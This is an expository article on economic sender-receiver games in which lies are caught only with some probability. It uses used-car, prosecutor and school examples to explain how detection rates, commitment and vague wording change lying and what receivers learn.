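# Communication when lies are detected only with some probability

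## What it means to catch a lie with some probability

In game theory, a sender-receiver game is one in which the sender knows a fact and makes a statement about it to the receiver, who then makes a decision that affects them both. For example, a seller describes a used car to a buyer, a witness answers a judge, or a government makes the case for a war. Kartik (2009) observes in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* that most theoretical work on such games falls into two families. In one, the sender can say anything without penalty, and in the other, she can withhold information but cannot lie. Much real communication falls between the two. Buyers notice some evasions and miss others, fact-checkers check only some speeches, and researchers now build imperfect lie detectors that use the internal activity of language models. The theory of probabilistic lie detection is about how the chance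 of getting caught changes what senders say, and whether receivers make better decisions as a result.

A used-car sale has all the parts of the game. The state is whether the car is good or bad. The seller knows the state, but the buyer knows only that one car in three on this market is good. The seller sends a message, "the car is good" or "the car is bad". A detector may then flag the message. The buyer hears the message, sees whether it was flagged, and takes an action, either buying or walking away. The seller gets a payoff of 1 from a sale and 0 otherwise, whatever the state. The buyer gets 1 for a right decision (buying a good car or leaving a bad one) and 0 for a wrong one, so he buys if he thinks the car is at least as likely to be good as bad. *Bayesian Persuasion with Lie Detection* (Min and Ederer, 2025) analyses a game of this kind. In other models, the two sides' interests partly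 align. In *Lies and Consequences* (Balbuzanov, 2019), the state is a number between 0 and 1. The receiver wants an action equal to the state, while the sender wants one that is higher by a fixed amount b, the bias.

The buyer revises his belief by Bayes' rule. He considers all the cases in which he would have heard and seen what he just did, and works out what share of them involve good cars. To do this, he needs a belief about how often owners of good and bad cars make each claim. Suppose that owners of good cars always say "good" and owners of bad cars say it half the time. If 100 of 300 cars are good, then 100 good cars and 100 bad ones are called "good", so the buyer who hears this claim believes it with probability one half. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies, with beliefs to match, in which neither side gains by changing its own strategy. In equilibrium, the buyer therefore knows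 how often sellers lie, but not whether this one is lying. An equilibrium is fully revealing if the buyer always ends up learning the state.

### Lying and deceiving

*Lying and Deception in Games* (Sobel 2020) separates lying from deception, which people conflate in ordinary speech. It defines lying only by the accepted meaning of words, regardless of the listener or the speaker's motive. A message such as "the car has had one or two owners" picks out a set of states. The message is true if the actual state is in the set and a lie if it is not, and it is the whole truth if the set contains only the actual state. Many philosophers also require an intention to deceive. Sobel does not, and cites an experiment by Coleman and Kay in which people judged eight short stories, and the speaker's belief that a statement was false counted most toward calling it a lie. The sender in these games knows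 the state, so she believes a statement is false exactly when it is false.

A message is deceptive if it leaves the receiver's beliefs further from the truth than another message available to the sender would have. When there are only two possible states, this means another message would have led the receiver to assign a higher probability to the true one. The comparison is with the other message, not with the receiver's earlier beliefs, so a message can bring him closer to the truth and still deceive him.

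Lying and deception can each occur without the other. Letters of recommendation overstate the candidate's abilities, and if every reader discounts them correctly, the letters contain lies that deceive nobody. Sobel calls this puffery. A seller might also say "it passed its inspection in March", which is true, knowing that the gearbox failed in June. Misleading people with true statements is usually called paltering. Less obviously, deception can also persist in equilibrium. In the market where owners of bad cars lie half the time, the buyer's belief of one half that the car is good is correct on average. Yet an owner of a bad car who says "good" deceives him, because an honest "bad" would have taken his belief to zero.

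In most of this literature, lie detection means detecting literal falsehoods, so it misses paltering, which is misleading people with true statements. Min and Ederer defend this choice partly as realistic, because fact-checkers check the text of a statement and not what readers will take it to imply, but it is still a real limitation. In *Truth and Deception* (2026), the sender bears separate costs for lying and deceiving. The language available to her is too coarse to express everything she knows, so a literally true statement does not guarantee an accurate understanding.

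### The detector and its silence

Two numbers describe a detector. The detection rate q is the probability that it flags a lie, and the false-alarm rate r is the probability that it flags a true statement. Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu (2018), writing with network security in mind in *Modeling and Analysis of Leaky Deception using Signaling Games with Evidence*, note that the detector can be a technology, such as a phishing filter in an email program, or the sender's own tendency to give herself away. We can assume without loss of generality that q is at least as large as r. If a detector flagged true statements more often than lies, the receiver would treat a flag as evidence of truth and the absence of a flag as evidence of a lie.

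When q equals r, the flags carry no information and the game is cheap talk. The simplest case is q = r = 0, where nothing is flagged. In the car market, cheap talk achieves nothing, because if buyers believed the claim "good", every seller would make it. Buyers would then learn nothing from the claim, so they would still put the chance of a good car at one in three and would not buy. Where interests partly agree, some information gets through, though with the kind of bias described above no equilibrium is fully revealing. At the other extreme, q = 1 and r = 0, so the detector flags every lie and no true claims. This is verifiable disclosure. The seller can still stay silent, but this does not help her much, because owners of good cars will say so and be believed, and buyers can infer that a silent seller has a bad one.

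Between the two ends something less intuitive happens. Take q = 0.6 and r = 0, and suppose that every seller says "good". Of the 200 false claims the detector flags 120 and misses 80. The 100 true claims all pass. A buyer who hears "good" and sees no flag is therefore facing one of 180 cars, of which 100 are good, and his belief rises from 0.33 to 0.56:

(1/3) / (1/3 + 2/3 × 0.4) = 0.56

Every seller sends the same message, so the receiver learns nothing from it. In Pawlick and colleagues' account, the receiver updates first on the message and then on the alarm, and here only the second update changes the receiver's belief. The receiver also learns from both message and signal in a more recent model, presented in *Strategic Disinformation Generation and Detection* (Yang, Yao and Zhou, 2025). Because the absence of an alarm is evidence, an unflagged message "carries credibility for the state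 it denotes", as Min and Ederer put it, even when the message is an undetected lie.

In this example the effect is large enough to change the decision. With no detector the buyer never buys, and not one of the 200 bad cars finds an owner. With the detector he buys whenever there is no flag, and 80 of them do. It would be wrong to conclude that the detector has made liars more credible on average. When the car is bad, the buyer's average belief that it is good falls from 0.33 to 0.22. But that average is made up of 0 when the lie is caught and 0.56 when it is not, and because the buyer acts on a threshold of one half, the spread works in the seller's favour. The buyer gains as well: he now decides correctly in 220 cases out of 300, against 200 if he always walks away. (At q = 0.4 the belief after an unflagged claim would be only 0.45, and he would still walk away.)

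These strategies form an equilibrium, provided that buyers would believe a seller who admitted that a car was bad. The owner of a bad car sells it 40 percent of the time if he lies and never sells it if he admits that it is bad, while the owner of a good car always sells.

False alarms make both a flag and silence weaker evidence. If r were 0.2, the detector would also flag 20 of the 100 good cars. After a flag, the belief that the car is good would then be 0.14 instead of 0, and silence would raise it only to 0.50.

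### Checks on the state, and costs of lying

Lie detection differs from state verification, which reveals the true state whatever the sender said. Suppose a mechanic examines 60 percent of the cars, picked at random, and tells the buyer what he finds. For the cars he doesn't examine, the claim "good" leaves the buyer's belief at 0.33, because he is equally likely to skip good and bad cars. If the buyer instead has a lie detector that catches 60 percent of lies, the absence of a flag makes him more confident that the car is good.

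Min and Ederer point out that traditional fact-checking has three outcomes (true, false and unchecked), and that their model is closer to a platform that flags misinformation. If a fact-checker picks claims without regard to their truth, readers should not trust a claim more because it is unchecked. On a platform that labels only falsehoods, a post without a label does seem somewhat more credible, even if it is false.

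A lying cost, by contrast, is a burden the sender bears for saying something false, whether or not anyone notices. It could be the work of forging a service book, or plain discomfort. In Kartik's model, lying has such a cost but nobody can detect it. The cost can influence what the sender says, but it gives the receiver no new evidence afterwards. Fines make the distinction less clear, because a fine F on every exposed lie amounts to an expected cost of q × F. For this reason, Balbuzanov suggests that his model can be read as an explanation of where lying costs come from. Some settings combine verification with a penalty. In an auditing example that Sobel takes from Madarász, the sender earns an amount B for a favourable report and pays a larger penalty P if the receiver audits the report and finds it false. The audit is state verification, and only a sender who gets caught pays the penalty.

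### Commitment

So far the seller has decided what to say after seeing the car. Some senders can instead commit, which means they fix how they will report each state before they learn it and cannot change this later. A school's grading policy is an everyday example. Suppose that a third of the students are strong, that employers hire anyone at least as likely to be strong as weak, and that the school wants everybody hired. The school announces a binding rule that it will recommend every strong student and a randomly chosen half of the weak ones. A recommended student is then strong with probability one half, so employers hire all the recommended students, and two thirds of the class get jobs.

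If the school instead decides student by student, it gains by recommending weak students too. Employers foresee this, so its recommendations become uninformative and nobody gets hired. Commitment helps the sender by removing the temptation to recommend everyone, which would destroy her credibility.

The standard version of the argument comes from Kamenica and Gentzkow's *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011). A prosecutor faces a judge who thinks the defendant is guilty with probability 0.3. If the prosecutor chooses the investigation in advance and reports its result truthfully, he wins a conviction 60 percent of the time; with cheap talk he never does. Kamenica and Lin (2024) prove in *Commitment and Randomization in Communication* that, except in knife-edge cases, the sender benefits from commitment if and only if her best rule randomises. In the school example, the randomisation is the lottery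 among weak students, which treats students differently even though they are alike in every relevant respect.

Commitment this strong is a demanding assumption, but it has real counterparts. Kamenica and Gentzkow mention clinical trials, whose designers must register the protocol before the first patient enrols. A seller alone with a buyer makes no such binding commitment. Min and Ederer also treat the case where the sender's promise binds only with some probability. The assumption matters a good deal for lie detection. Min and Ederer's committed sender lies more as q rises, while in an earlier cheap-talk model by Dziuda and Salas, better detection reduces lying.

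### Who sees the flag, what it costs, and who knows q

In Balbuzanov's model, only the receiver sees the flag when a lie is detected. This hardly matters to the sender in a single exchange, because she has already spoken. It would matter if she could retract her statement and try another, or if future buyers saw the flag and remembered it.

A bigger choice is whether getting caught carries a penalty. In Min and Ederer's model, a flag hurts the sender only through how the receiver responds. Balbuzanov contrasts settings like this with tax reporting, where a cheat risks a fine or prison. In the car market, owners of bad cars lie mainly because there is no penalty. They cannot sell honestly, so they have nothing to lose by lying. If detected lies were fined and q = 0.6, a lie would succeed 40 percent of the time and draw a fine 60 percent of the time, so any fine above two thirds of the value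 of a sale would make lying unprofitable. Buyers could then fully believe an unflagged claim, even though the detector would be no better than before.

Finally, both models assume that q is common knowledge, which is probably their least realistic assumption. *An axiomatic model of robust Bayesian persuasion* (2026) includes a sender who faces a set of possible fact-checking probabilities. With a single probability and two states, the model reduces to Min and Ederer's. The receiver may also be wrong about q, and overestimating it makes undetected lies more convincing. If buyers believe that the detector catches 90 percent of lies when it catches 60, an unflagged "good" raises their belief to 0.83 when it should be 0.56.

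## How an uncommitted sender's honesty changes as the detection rate rises

A sender without commitment chooses what to say after learning the state, so she tells the truth only when no lie would serve her better. In one of the two main models, her honesty rises steadily with the detection rate. In the other, a detector that catches 5% of lies can be enough to make her completely honest, but one that catches 99% can fail to do so.

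### Cheap talk and full disclosure

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) introduced the standard model of cheap talk. In its best-known version, every state between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The receiver wants an action equal to the state, and the sender wants one higher by the bias b. Each suffers a loss equal to the square of the distance between the action taken and the one they wanted. If b = 0.1 and the receiver believed exact reports, a sender in state 0.5 would report 0.6. If the receiver learned to subtract 0.1 from every report, the sender would report 0.7. No fixed discount stops the exaggeration, so exact reports cannot be credible.

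Vaguer reports can be. Sobel and Crawford proved that in every equilibrium the sender in effect reports only which of several intervals contains the state. With b = 0.1 the most informative equilibrium has two intervals, "below 0.3" and "above 0.3", and the receiver responds with their midpoints, 0.15 and 0.65. A sender at exactly 0.3 wants 0.4, which lies 0.25 from each of these actions, so she does not care which message she sends. Senders in lower states prefer the lower action and senders in higher states prefer the higher one. Three intervals would require a bias below 1/12, and from b = 1/4 upwards nothing gets through at all. (The theorem is correct, but the original proof contained errors, which Kono and Kandori repaired in their *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, published in 2021.)

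This coarseness hurts both sides. The receiver's average loss is 0.031, compared with 0.083 if he heard nothing and zero if he knew the state. The sender's average loss is 0.041, compared with 0.01 if the receiver always learned the state. So she too would do better on average if he could trust her, and she wants to exaggerate only once she knows the state.

At q = 1 the sender can no longer mislead by saying something false, but she can still withhold information. *Signaling Games* (2007) gives the example of a doctor who hangs diplomas on the wall. Patients can reasonably assume that the diplomas are genuine, because the penalties for forging them are large. But nothing obliges the doctor to display them all, so patients still have to decide what to infer from the absence of a diploma.

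Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, and Grossman (1981), in a paper on warranties, described what economists now call unravelling. Suppose that senders in every state below 0.6 stay silent. The receiver responds to silence with an action equal to the average of those states, 0.3. A sender at 0.6 can raise the action from 0.3 to 0.6 by disclosing her state, so she does. The average state of the remaining silent senders is slightly lower, so the receiver's response to silence falls, and the sender at the top of that group wants to disclose too. The process stops only when the receiver takes silence to mean the lowest state.

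A perfect lie detector sets off the same process even if the sender can lie. The receiver recognises every lie, so lying is just another way to withhold the state. In the game in Balbuzanov's *Lies and consequences*, full revelation is the only equilibrium outcome at q = 1.

### Full revelation with an imperfect detector

Balbuzanov's model keeps the preferences from Crawford and Sobel's model and adds a detector that never flags a true statement. In the basic version, every message is precise, such as "the state is 0.4". When the detection rate q is below 1, a fully revealing equilibrium also requires messages to be literally true. If the two sides instead shared a code in which a sender at 0.6 always said "0.2", the receiver would expect that message to be a lie. A flag on it would not surprise him, so a sender at 0.5 could use it with impunity. Only a true report exposes imitators to a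 flag that the honest sender does not risk.

Suppose, then, that the receiver believes every unflagged report, and responds to a flagged report of m with some other action P. A sender in state s who falsely reports m has an expected loss of

q × (s + b − P)² + (1 − q) × (s + b − m)²

The sender best placed to tell this lie is the one whose preferred action, s + b, equals the weighted average qP + (1 − q)m. Her expected loss is

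q × (1 − q) × (P − m)²

An honest sender loses b² in every state, so the receiver can deter the lie if the second expression is at least b². He cannot change q or b, but he can choose P, and lying becomes a worse gamble the further P is from the claim. Balbuzanov's receiver chooses the P furthest from the claim, which is action 1 if the flagged claim is below 0.5 and action 0 if it is 0.5 or more.

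Suppose the sender's bias is b = 0.1 and a lie is detected with probability q = 0.5. A sender who observes 0.3 wants the receiver to choose 0.4. If she tells the truth, the receiver chooses 0.3 and her loss is 0.1² = 0.01. If she claims 0.4, the receiver chooses 0.4 when the lie goes undetected, for no loss, and 1 when it is detected, for a loss of 0.6² = 0.36. Her expected loss from lying is 0.18, eighteen times her loss from telling the truth.

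The hardest claim to deter is 0.5, because neither extreme is more than half a unit away. For that claim the condition becomes q(1 − q)/4 ≥ b². The product q(1 − q) is never larger than 1/4, a value it reaches at q = 1/2, so b cannot exceed 1/4, and Balbuzanov proves that no other choice of punishing actions gets round this limit. Solving the condition for q gives the lowest detection rate that works. The highest rate comes from a different set of claims, those below 2b. In full, for q below 1, a fully revealing equilibrium exists if and only if b is at most 1/4 and q lies between

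1/2 − √(1 − 16b²)/2 and 1/2 + √(1 − 4b²/(1 − 2b)²)/2

| Bias b | Lowest q | Highest q below 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.997 |
| 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.98 |
| 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.95 |
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.87 |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

These bounds are for quadratic losses. Other convex losses give different bounds, but Balbuzanov shows that when b is below 1/4, some range of detection rates around one half always works, and rates close to 0 or just below 1 always fail. The same pattern holds when the bias varies with the state.

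A detection rate as low as 4 percent is enough only because the punishing action is so severe. That punishment can be credible. Nobody lies in a fully revealing equilibrium, so the receiver never sees a flag, and Bayes' rule doesn't restrict what he would believe if he did. If he would believe that a sender caught falsely claiming 0.4 is in state 1, then action 1 is his best response. In Balbuzanov's example, a lawyer gives an eyewitness prominence if he catches the witness pretending to know little, and keeps the witness off the stand if he catches the witness pretending to know a lot.

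The direction of the punishment makes sense because the receiver knows that the sender wants to push the action up, so a flagged claim of 0.4 looks more like an overstatement by a sender at 0.3 than an understatement by a sender at 1. The size of the punishment is harder to accept. If a flag could move the receiver's action at most 0.3 away from the claim, the range for b = 0.1 would shrink to between 0.13 and 0.87. If a flag always moved the action by less than 0.2, which is twice the bias, no detection rate below 1 would produce full honesty. The very low rates in the table are best read as showing what extreme beliefs can support.

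### Lying in order to get caught

The lower bound on q exists because a detector that rarely catches lies does little to deter lying. The upper bound is less intuitive. With b = 0.1 again and q = 0.99, a sender could falsely claim "the state is 0.15".

Suppose the receiver responds to a flag on this claim with action 0. This low response does not deter a sender whose state is 0 from lying. If she is caught, she gets action 0, the same as if she had been honest. One time in a hundred she escapes detection and gets action 0.15, which is closer to the 0.1 she wants.

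Suppose the receiver responds to a detected lie with action 1 instead. This deters the sender at 0 from lying, but gives a reason to lie to the sender at 0.9, whose favourite action is 1. If she tells the truth, she gets action 0.9 and loses 0.01. If she claims 0.15, the detector catches her 99% of the time and she gets her favourite action. The other 1% of the time the receiver believes her and she loses 0.72, so her expected loss is only about 0.007. She therefore lies in order to get caught. An intermediate response doesn't help, because it is the favourite action of some other sender, who is closer to 0.15 and so loses less if the receiver believes her.

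At q = 0.9 the same sender would tell the truth, since her expected loss from the lie would be 0.07. She stays honest because the weaker detector leaves a serious risk that the receiver will believe the lie. At q = 1 the difficulty disappears instead because lies by the sender at 0 are always detected, so the receiver can respond to every flag with action 0.

At high detection rates, action 0 is a safe response to claims of 2b or more. For example, when b = 0.1, a sender at 0 prefers action 0.1. If she claimed 0.2 and the receiver believed her, he would choose 0.2, which is as far from 0.1 as 0 is. Claims just below 2b are harder to handle because they need a response of 1, which is 1 − 2b away. Substituting that distance into the condition gives the upper bound.

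The best outcome available to the receiver therefore gets slightly worse when q rises past the upper bound, and recovers only at q = 1. With b = 0.1 and any q above the bound, in one equilibrium all senders below 0.2 make the same claim and all those above tell the truth. The receiver's average loss is then 0.0007, compared with 0.031 under cheap talk. Balbuzanov notes that in such equilibria the group of low senders making the same claim can shrink to nothing as q approaches 1.

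The failure also depends on the sender losing nothing from exposure itself. Suppose instead that being caught lowers the sender's payoff by a small amount e, perhaps through embarrassment, whatever the receiver does next. Balbuzanov shows that full revelation is then possible whenever q is at least b²/(b² + e), if the receiver responds to every flag with action 0. For b = 0.1, a penalty of 0.0002 is enough to close the whole gap below q = 1. That penalty is a fiftieth of what the sender loses anyway by telling the truth.

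### Vague statements and obvious lies

Part of the problem is that the sender must name an exact number, so in state 0.9 any low number she names is false. Balbuzanov also considers a richer language in which the sender may name an interval, and her statement is true if the state lies anywhere in it. Full revelation is then possible for every q from the lower bound in the table up to 1, so the upper bound no longer applies.

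When q is at least one half and b is below 1/4, one equilibrium resembles the unravelling argument. A sender at 0.15 says "between 0.15 and 0.95", and a sender at 0.6 says "at least 0.6". The receiver assumes the least favourable state, the bottom of the interval, and chooses that as his action, so he learns the state exactly from a statement whose literal meaning is vague. If the sender uses wording that nobody uses in this equilibrium, such as "the state is 0.5", the receiver chooses action 0 whether or not the detector flags it, unless it is a flagged interval that includes 0, such as "between 0 and 0.4", in which case he chooses the upper end.

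If the sender at 0.9 who wanted to get caught says "between 0.15 and 0.95", her statement is true, so the detector doesn't flag it and the receiver chooses 0.15. The same statement is false for a sender at 0.97, but the receiver responds to a flag on it by choosing 0.95, which is lower than the 0.97 she gets by being honest. It is also false for senders below 0.15, and for them 0.95 is far too high. The receiver can therefore punish low senders severely without rewarding high ones for getting caught.

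Another objection is that a sender who wants to get caught can surely lie badly on purpose, whereas the model assumes that a lie escapes detection with probability 1 − q however the sender tells it. With precise messages, lying badly would prevent full revelation even at q = 0.5, because the sender at 0.9 could make an absurdly low claim, guarantee detection, and get action 1.

Balbuzanov replies that such "obvious lies" would probably look different to the receiver from lies meant to deceive. The sender might act exaggeratedly nervous or contradict facts that everyone knows, whereas a serious lie would contain at most a subtle inconsistency. The receiver could then respond to obvious lies with action 0, and no sender above the lowest state would want to tell one. This assumes the receiver can tell a clumsy liar from somebody acting clumsy, which some people would dispute. The vague-language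 equilibrium doesn't require this skill. No response to a flagged statement in that equilibrium is better for the sender than telling the truth, so she isn't tempted to lie even when detection is certain.

### When the sender always wants the highest action

So far the sender has wanted an action only a little above the state, so the receiver could punish her with one that was too high. Many senders instead want the highest action they can get, as when a job applicant wants the employer to think as well of her as possible, whatever her ability. Dziuda and Salas analyse this case in *Communication with Detectable Deceit* (2018), with the same kind of detector. As Min and Ederer point out, full revelation is now impossible for any q below 1. The receiver's worst punishment for a liar is to choose 0, which a sender in the lowest state gets anyway by telling the truth.

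*Cheap talk and Lie detection* (Sadakane and Tam, 2022) describes the equilibrium that Dziuda and Salas found, which has two cutoffs, t and l, with t below l. Senders tell the truth if the state is above t, and otherwise lie by claiming a randomly chosen state above l. When a claim is flagged as a lie, the receiver learns that the state is below t. An unflagged claim between t and l is certainly true, because no liar makes such a claim. An unflagged claim above l may come from an honest sender or from a liar who wasn't detected, and the receiver responds to all such claims as though the state were l.

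In a simple case, every state is equally likely, the receiver chooses the average of the states he considers possible, and he would believe an unflagged claim that he did not expect to hear. At q = 0.5 the cutoffs are then 0.4 and 0.6. A liar who gets caught receives 0.2, the average of the states below 0.4, and one who escapes receives 0.6, so lying is worth 0.4 on average. A sender at 0.3 prefers this to the 0.3 she would get by being honest, but a sender at 0.5 prefers the truth, which gives her 0.5. If she lied and were flagged, the receiver would group her with the worst senders. This implicit penalty keeps senders between the cutoffs honest even without a fine for lying.

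High senders are honest too, but the receiver does not fully believe them because he has to allow for undetected liars. A sender at 0.95 gets a response of only 0.6. All claims above l earn the same response because liars spread their lies across them. If "0.9" earned more than "0.8", every liar would say "0.9" until it earned less. Liars therefore make the highest claims most often.

In the general solution for this case, the share of senders who lie is t = 2(1 − q)/(4 − 3q), and the receiver's response to a high claim is l = 1 − t. As the detection rate q rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the share who lie falls from 40 percent to 25 percent, and the response to a high claim rises from 0.6 to 0.75. The receiver's average squared error is 0.083 when he learns nothing, 0.059 when q is 0.5, and 0.026 when q is 0.8. Min and Ederer report the same direction for Dziuda and Salas's baseline model. This is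 the clearest theoretical support for the common intuition that better lie detection reduces lying.

This result depends on the detector working automatically. Shaver (2025), in *Cheap Talk with Costly Verification*, observes that the detector keeps checking claims in the middle range even though only honest senders make them, and that these checks stop liars from making the same claims. A receiver who had to pay for each check would not check a claim he already knew to be true.

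The result also depends on what the receiver is assumed to believe after an unexpected event. In a model with a continuum of states, there are many claims that nobody makes in equilibrium and many flags that nobody triggers, and the receiver could in principle believe almost anything on seeing one. Dziuda and Salas impose two restrictions on these beliefs, and Min and Ederer note that both are needed, along with a special environment, to leave only one informative equilibrium. In a related model, Shaver narrows the possibilities by assuming that liars in different states all lie in the same way and that the receiver takes an unexpected claim at face value, as he might if senders occasionally told the truth by accident. These assumptions are reasonable, but they do not follow from the sender's incentives alone.

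### Several equilibria at the same detection rate

Balbuzanov's game with b = 0.1 and q = 0.5 has an equilibrium in which every sender tells the truth and another in which almost none do. In the second, all senders whose state is below 0.3 say "the state is 0" and all the others say "the state is 1". Nearly every statement is false, and the detector flags half of the false ones whatever the state, so the flags carry no information about it. The receiver ignores them and chooses 0.15 or 0.65, as he would with cheap talk. This second equilibrium exists at every detection rate below 1. If people were playing it, raising the detection rate from 10 percent to 90 percent would change neither how often they lie nor what the receiver learns.

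One reason to favour the honest equilibrium is that it gives the receiver everything he wants. Balbuzanov shows that, with quadratic losses, the sender also does at least as well in it on average as in any equilibrium where the states that share a message form an unbroken interval. A group of senders cannot upset it by announcing a new message with its own meaning, because the receiver would respond with something like the group's average state, and those at the top of the group would do better by reporting honestly. But these arguments show only that honesty would be stable and attractive once established, and people who have learned to ignore flags may have no way of reaching the honest equilibrium.

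The used-car market, where a third of the cars are good, has the same problem. When q = 0.4, an unflagged "good" cannot sell a car in equilibrium. If it could, every owner of a bad car would also say "good", and the buyer's belief that an unflagged car is good would stay below one half. Owners of good cars can still sell some of them by saying "bad". The detector flags 40 of every 100 such lies, and because it never flags a true statement, a flagged "bad" proves that the car is good. The buyer decides correctly in 240 cases out of 300.

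When q rises to 0.6, the same strange behaviour can continue, provided that the buyer would distrust an unexpected "good", and he then decides correctly in 260 cases. But the more natural equilibrium from the earlier example is also possible, in which every owner says "good" and the buyer is right only 220 times. If the better detector moves the market from the first equilibrium to the second, the buyer ends up worse off than he was with the weaker detector, and true statements fall from two thirds of all claims to one third. In the 2022 version of their paper, Min and Ederer state that without commitment the receiver always gains from a higher detection rate. Here that is correct within each equilibrium, but not when the market switches between them. In the 2025 version they remark that the many equilibria in cheap-talk models of lie detection make such comparisons difficult.

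The claim that honesty rises with the detection rate q is well founded for an uncommitted sender in the equilibrium that Dziuda and Salas select. It does not extend to a sender who can commit, because such a sender can respond to better detection by lying more. In Balbuzanov's game, whether honesty rises or falls depends on which equilibrium people play before and after q changes. Predicting the effect of a better detector therefore requires an assumption about what the receiver would believe after an unexpected claim or flag.

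## When a better detector leads to more lying

Better detection reduces lying in the equilibrium that Dziuda and Salas select, but a sender who can commit to a reporting rule in advance lies more as the detector improves. Min and Ederer prove that, up to a certain detection rate, her extra lies cancel out the receiver's entire benefit from better detection.

### Persuasion without a detector

Suppose a large dealer has 450 used cars, of which 150 are good, and buyers buy a car if they think it is at least as likely to be good as bad. Before inspecting the cars, the dealer publishes a binding rule for how she will describe them. She sells the most cars by calling all 150 good ones "good", along with a random 150 of the 300 bad ones. A car she calls "good" is then equally likely to be good or bad, so buyers buy all 300 of them.

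Kamenica and Gentzkow show why she cannot do better. After a rational buyer hears the description, his possible beliefs that the car is good must average to the belhe started with, here one third. The dealer can only choose how to spread his beliefs around that average. He buys if his belief is at least one half, and more confidence than that doesn't help her. If he refuses, she is no worse off if he is certain the car is bad. So the best spread uses only the beliefs 0 and 1/2, which average to one third if the higher one occurs two thirds of the time. The same arithmetic gives the prosecutor his 60 percent conviction rate (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3). Kamenica and Gentzkow also show that no other form of communication would give the sender a higher payoff.

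The buyer gains nothing from this. He makes the right decision on 300 of the 450 cars: the 150 good ones and the 150 bad ones the dealer admits to. He would do equally well by always walking away. Min and Ederer's scoring gives him half a point for each right decision in this case, so his average payoff is 0.333. If he always knew whether a car was good, it would be 0.5.

### How extra lies cancel out the detector

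The buyer now has a detector that catches a quarter of lies and never flags a true statement (q = 0.25, r = 0). If the dealer kept to her old rule, the buyer would benefit. The detector would expose about 38 of her 150 lies, and his belief after an unflagged "good" would rise to 0.57. But he needs only 0.5 to buy, so the dealer can lie more. She now calls 200 of the bad cars "good". The detector catches 50 of them and misses 150, which brings the belief after an unflagged "good" back to 0.5.

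At q = 0.5 she lies about all 300 bad cars, and again 150 get through. The buyer avoids 150 bad cars in each case. Without a detector, the dealer admits to all 150. At q = 0.25 she admits to 100 and the detector exposes 50, and at q = 0.5 the detector exposes all 150. So the detector only exposes bad cars that the dealer would have told the buyer about without it.

| Detection rate q | Bad cars she lies about | Good cars she lies about | Cars sold | Receiver's payoff |
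|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0% | 300 | 0.333 |
| 0.25 | 67% | 0% | 300 | 0.333 |
| 0.50 | 100% | 0% | 300 | 0.333 |
| 0.75 | 93% | 53% | 240 | 0.400 |
| 1 | any share | any share | 150 | 0.500 |

The general rule follows from the buyer's indifference. Write μ for the probability that a car is good, t for the belief at which the receiver acts, and x for the share of bad cars that the dealer calls "good". She raises x until

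μ / (μ + (1 − μ) × x × (1 − q)) = t

which gives

x = μ(1 − t) / (t(1 − μ)(1 − q))

As q rises, so does x, but it cannot exceed 1. It reaches 1 when the detection rate is

1 − μ(1 − t) / (t(1 − μ))

With μ = 1/3 and t = 1/2, this threshold is 0.5. Below it, better detection changes only what the dealer says. Min and Ederer find that the receiver's payoff also stays constant as detection improves if the false-alarm rate is sufficiently small.

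The threshold is higher for more cautious receivers. If the buyer had to be 90 percent sure before buying, the detector would have to catch more than 94 percent of lies before it did him any good. Without a detector, a dealer facing such a buyer can lie about only about 17 of her 300 bad cars, so she has many honest admissions left to turn into lies as detection improves. If 45 percent of the cars were good and the buyer had to be only 50 percent sure, the threshold would be 18 percent.

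State verification does not have this problem. If a mechanic examines a random quarter of the cars and tells the buyer the results, the dealer's words matter only for the other cars. Min and Ederer point out that her best rule is then the same as with no detector. The buyer is right about every examined car and two thirds of the rest, so his payoff is 0.375. With a lie detector that has the same 25 percent rate, his payoff stays at 0.333.

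### Why she starts lying about good cars

Above the threshold, the dealer already lies about every bad car, so she cannot lie more. At q = 0.75, if she called every car "good", she would sell the 150 good cars and the 75 bad ones that escaped detection. After an unflagged "good", the buyer would believe the car was good with probability 0.67, which is higher than a sale requires.

The dealer does better by calling 80 of the good cars "bad". The detector flags 60 of these false statements. There are only two states, so the buyer knows these 60 cars are good and takes them. The dealer also truthfully calls 20 bad cars "bad", and the detector never flags a true statement. The buyer can't tell these 20 cars from the 20 unflagged good ones, so he believes each is good with probability one half and buys all 40. She calls the remaining 70 good cars and 280 bad cars "good". The detector catches 210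 of those 280 lies, which leaves 70 good cars and 70 bad ones unflagged, and the buyer takes these too. She sells 240 cars in all, 15 more than if she had called them all "good".

The good cars sell whatever she says about them, so she can call some of them "bad" as cover for the bad cars. She can then tell the truth about a few bad cars, which is the only way to avoid risking a flag on them, and still sell them. As q approaches 1, few of the good cars she calls "bad" escape a flag, so they provide less cover and she goes back to lying about nearly every bad car.

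In this range, better detection finally helps the receiver and hurts the dealer. At q = 0.75, 80 percent of her statements are false and 80 percent of his decisions are right. With no detector, a third of her statements are false and two thirds of his decisions are right. Counting false statements is therefore a poor way to judge how well a detector works. The lies about good cars are probably the least realistic part of the model, since they require buyers to accept a car that its own seller calls bad. The result that weak detection gets cancelled out doesn't depend on these lies.

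### Three or more states, and vague words

Catching a lie reveals the truth if there are only two states, but with three or more it rules out only one of them. Min and Ederer prove that a committed sender can then make detection useless at any detection probability q, even q = 1, provided that the receiver still has only two actions and the sender wants the receiver to take the same action in every state.

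Suppose that equal numbers of cars are excellent, fair and poor, with values of 1, 0.5 and 0, and that the buyer will buy only if he expects a value of at least 0.75. The dealer calls every excellent or fair car "poor" and every poor car "excellent". A buyer who knows this rule buys when he hears "poor", because the car is then excellent or fair, with an average value of 0.75. He would rather turn down the fair cars, but the detector can't help him identify them. Every statement the dealer makes is false, so a perfect detector flags them all, and from a flag on "poor" the buyer learns only that the car is not poor, which he already knew.

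This example needs a detector that reports only that a statement is false, and buyers who have learned to treat "poor" as a recommendation. A published fact-check usually also gives the correct information, which would let buyers tell fair cars from excellent ones. It is hard to imagine a real dealer doing this, but the example proves that checking literal truth does not necessarily constrain someone who controls what her words mean.

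Vague statements give the sender a more practical way to avoid detection. In the earlier market with two kinds of car, the dealer could say "sold as seen", meaning that the car may be good or bad. This is true of every car, so the detector never flags it. She says it about all 150 good cars and 150 of the bad ones, and admits that the other 150 are bad. A buyer who hears "sold as seen" believes the car is good with probability one half, so he buys. The dealer therefore sells 300 cars without lying, whatever the detection rate.

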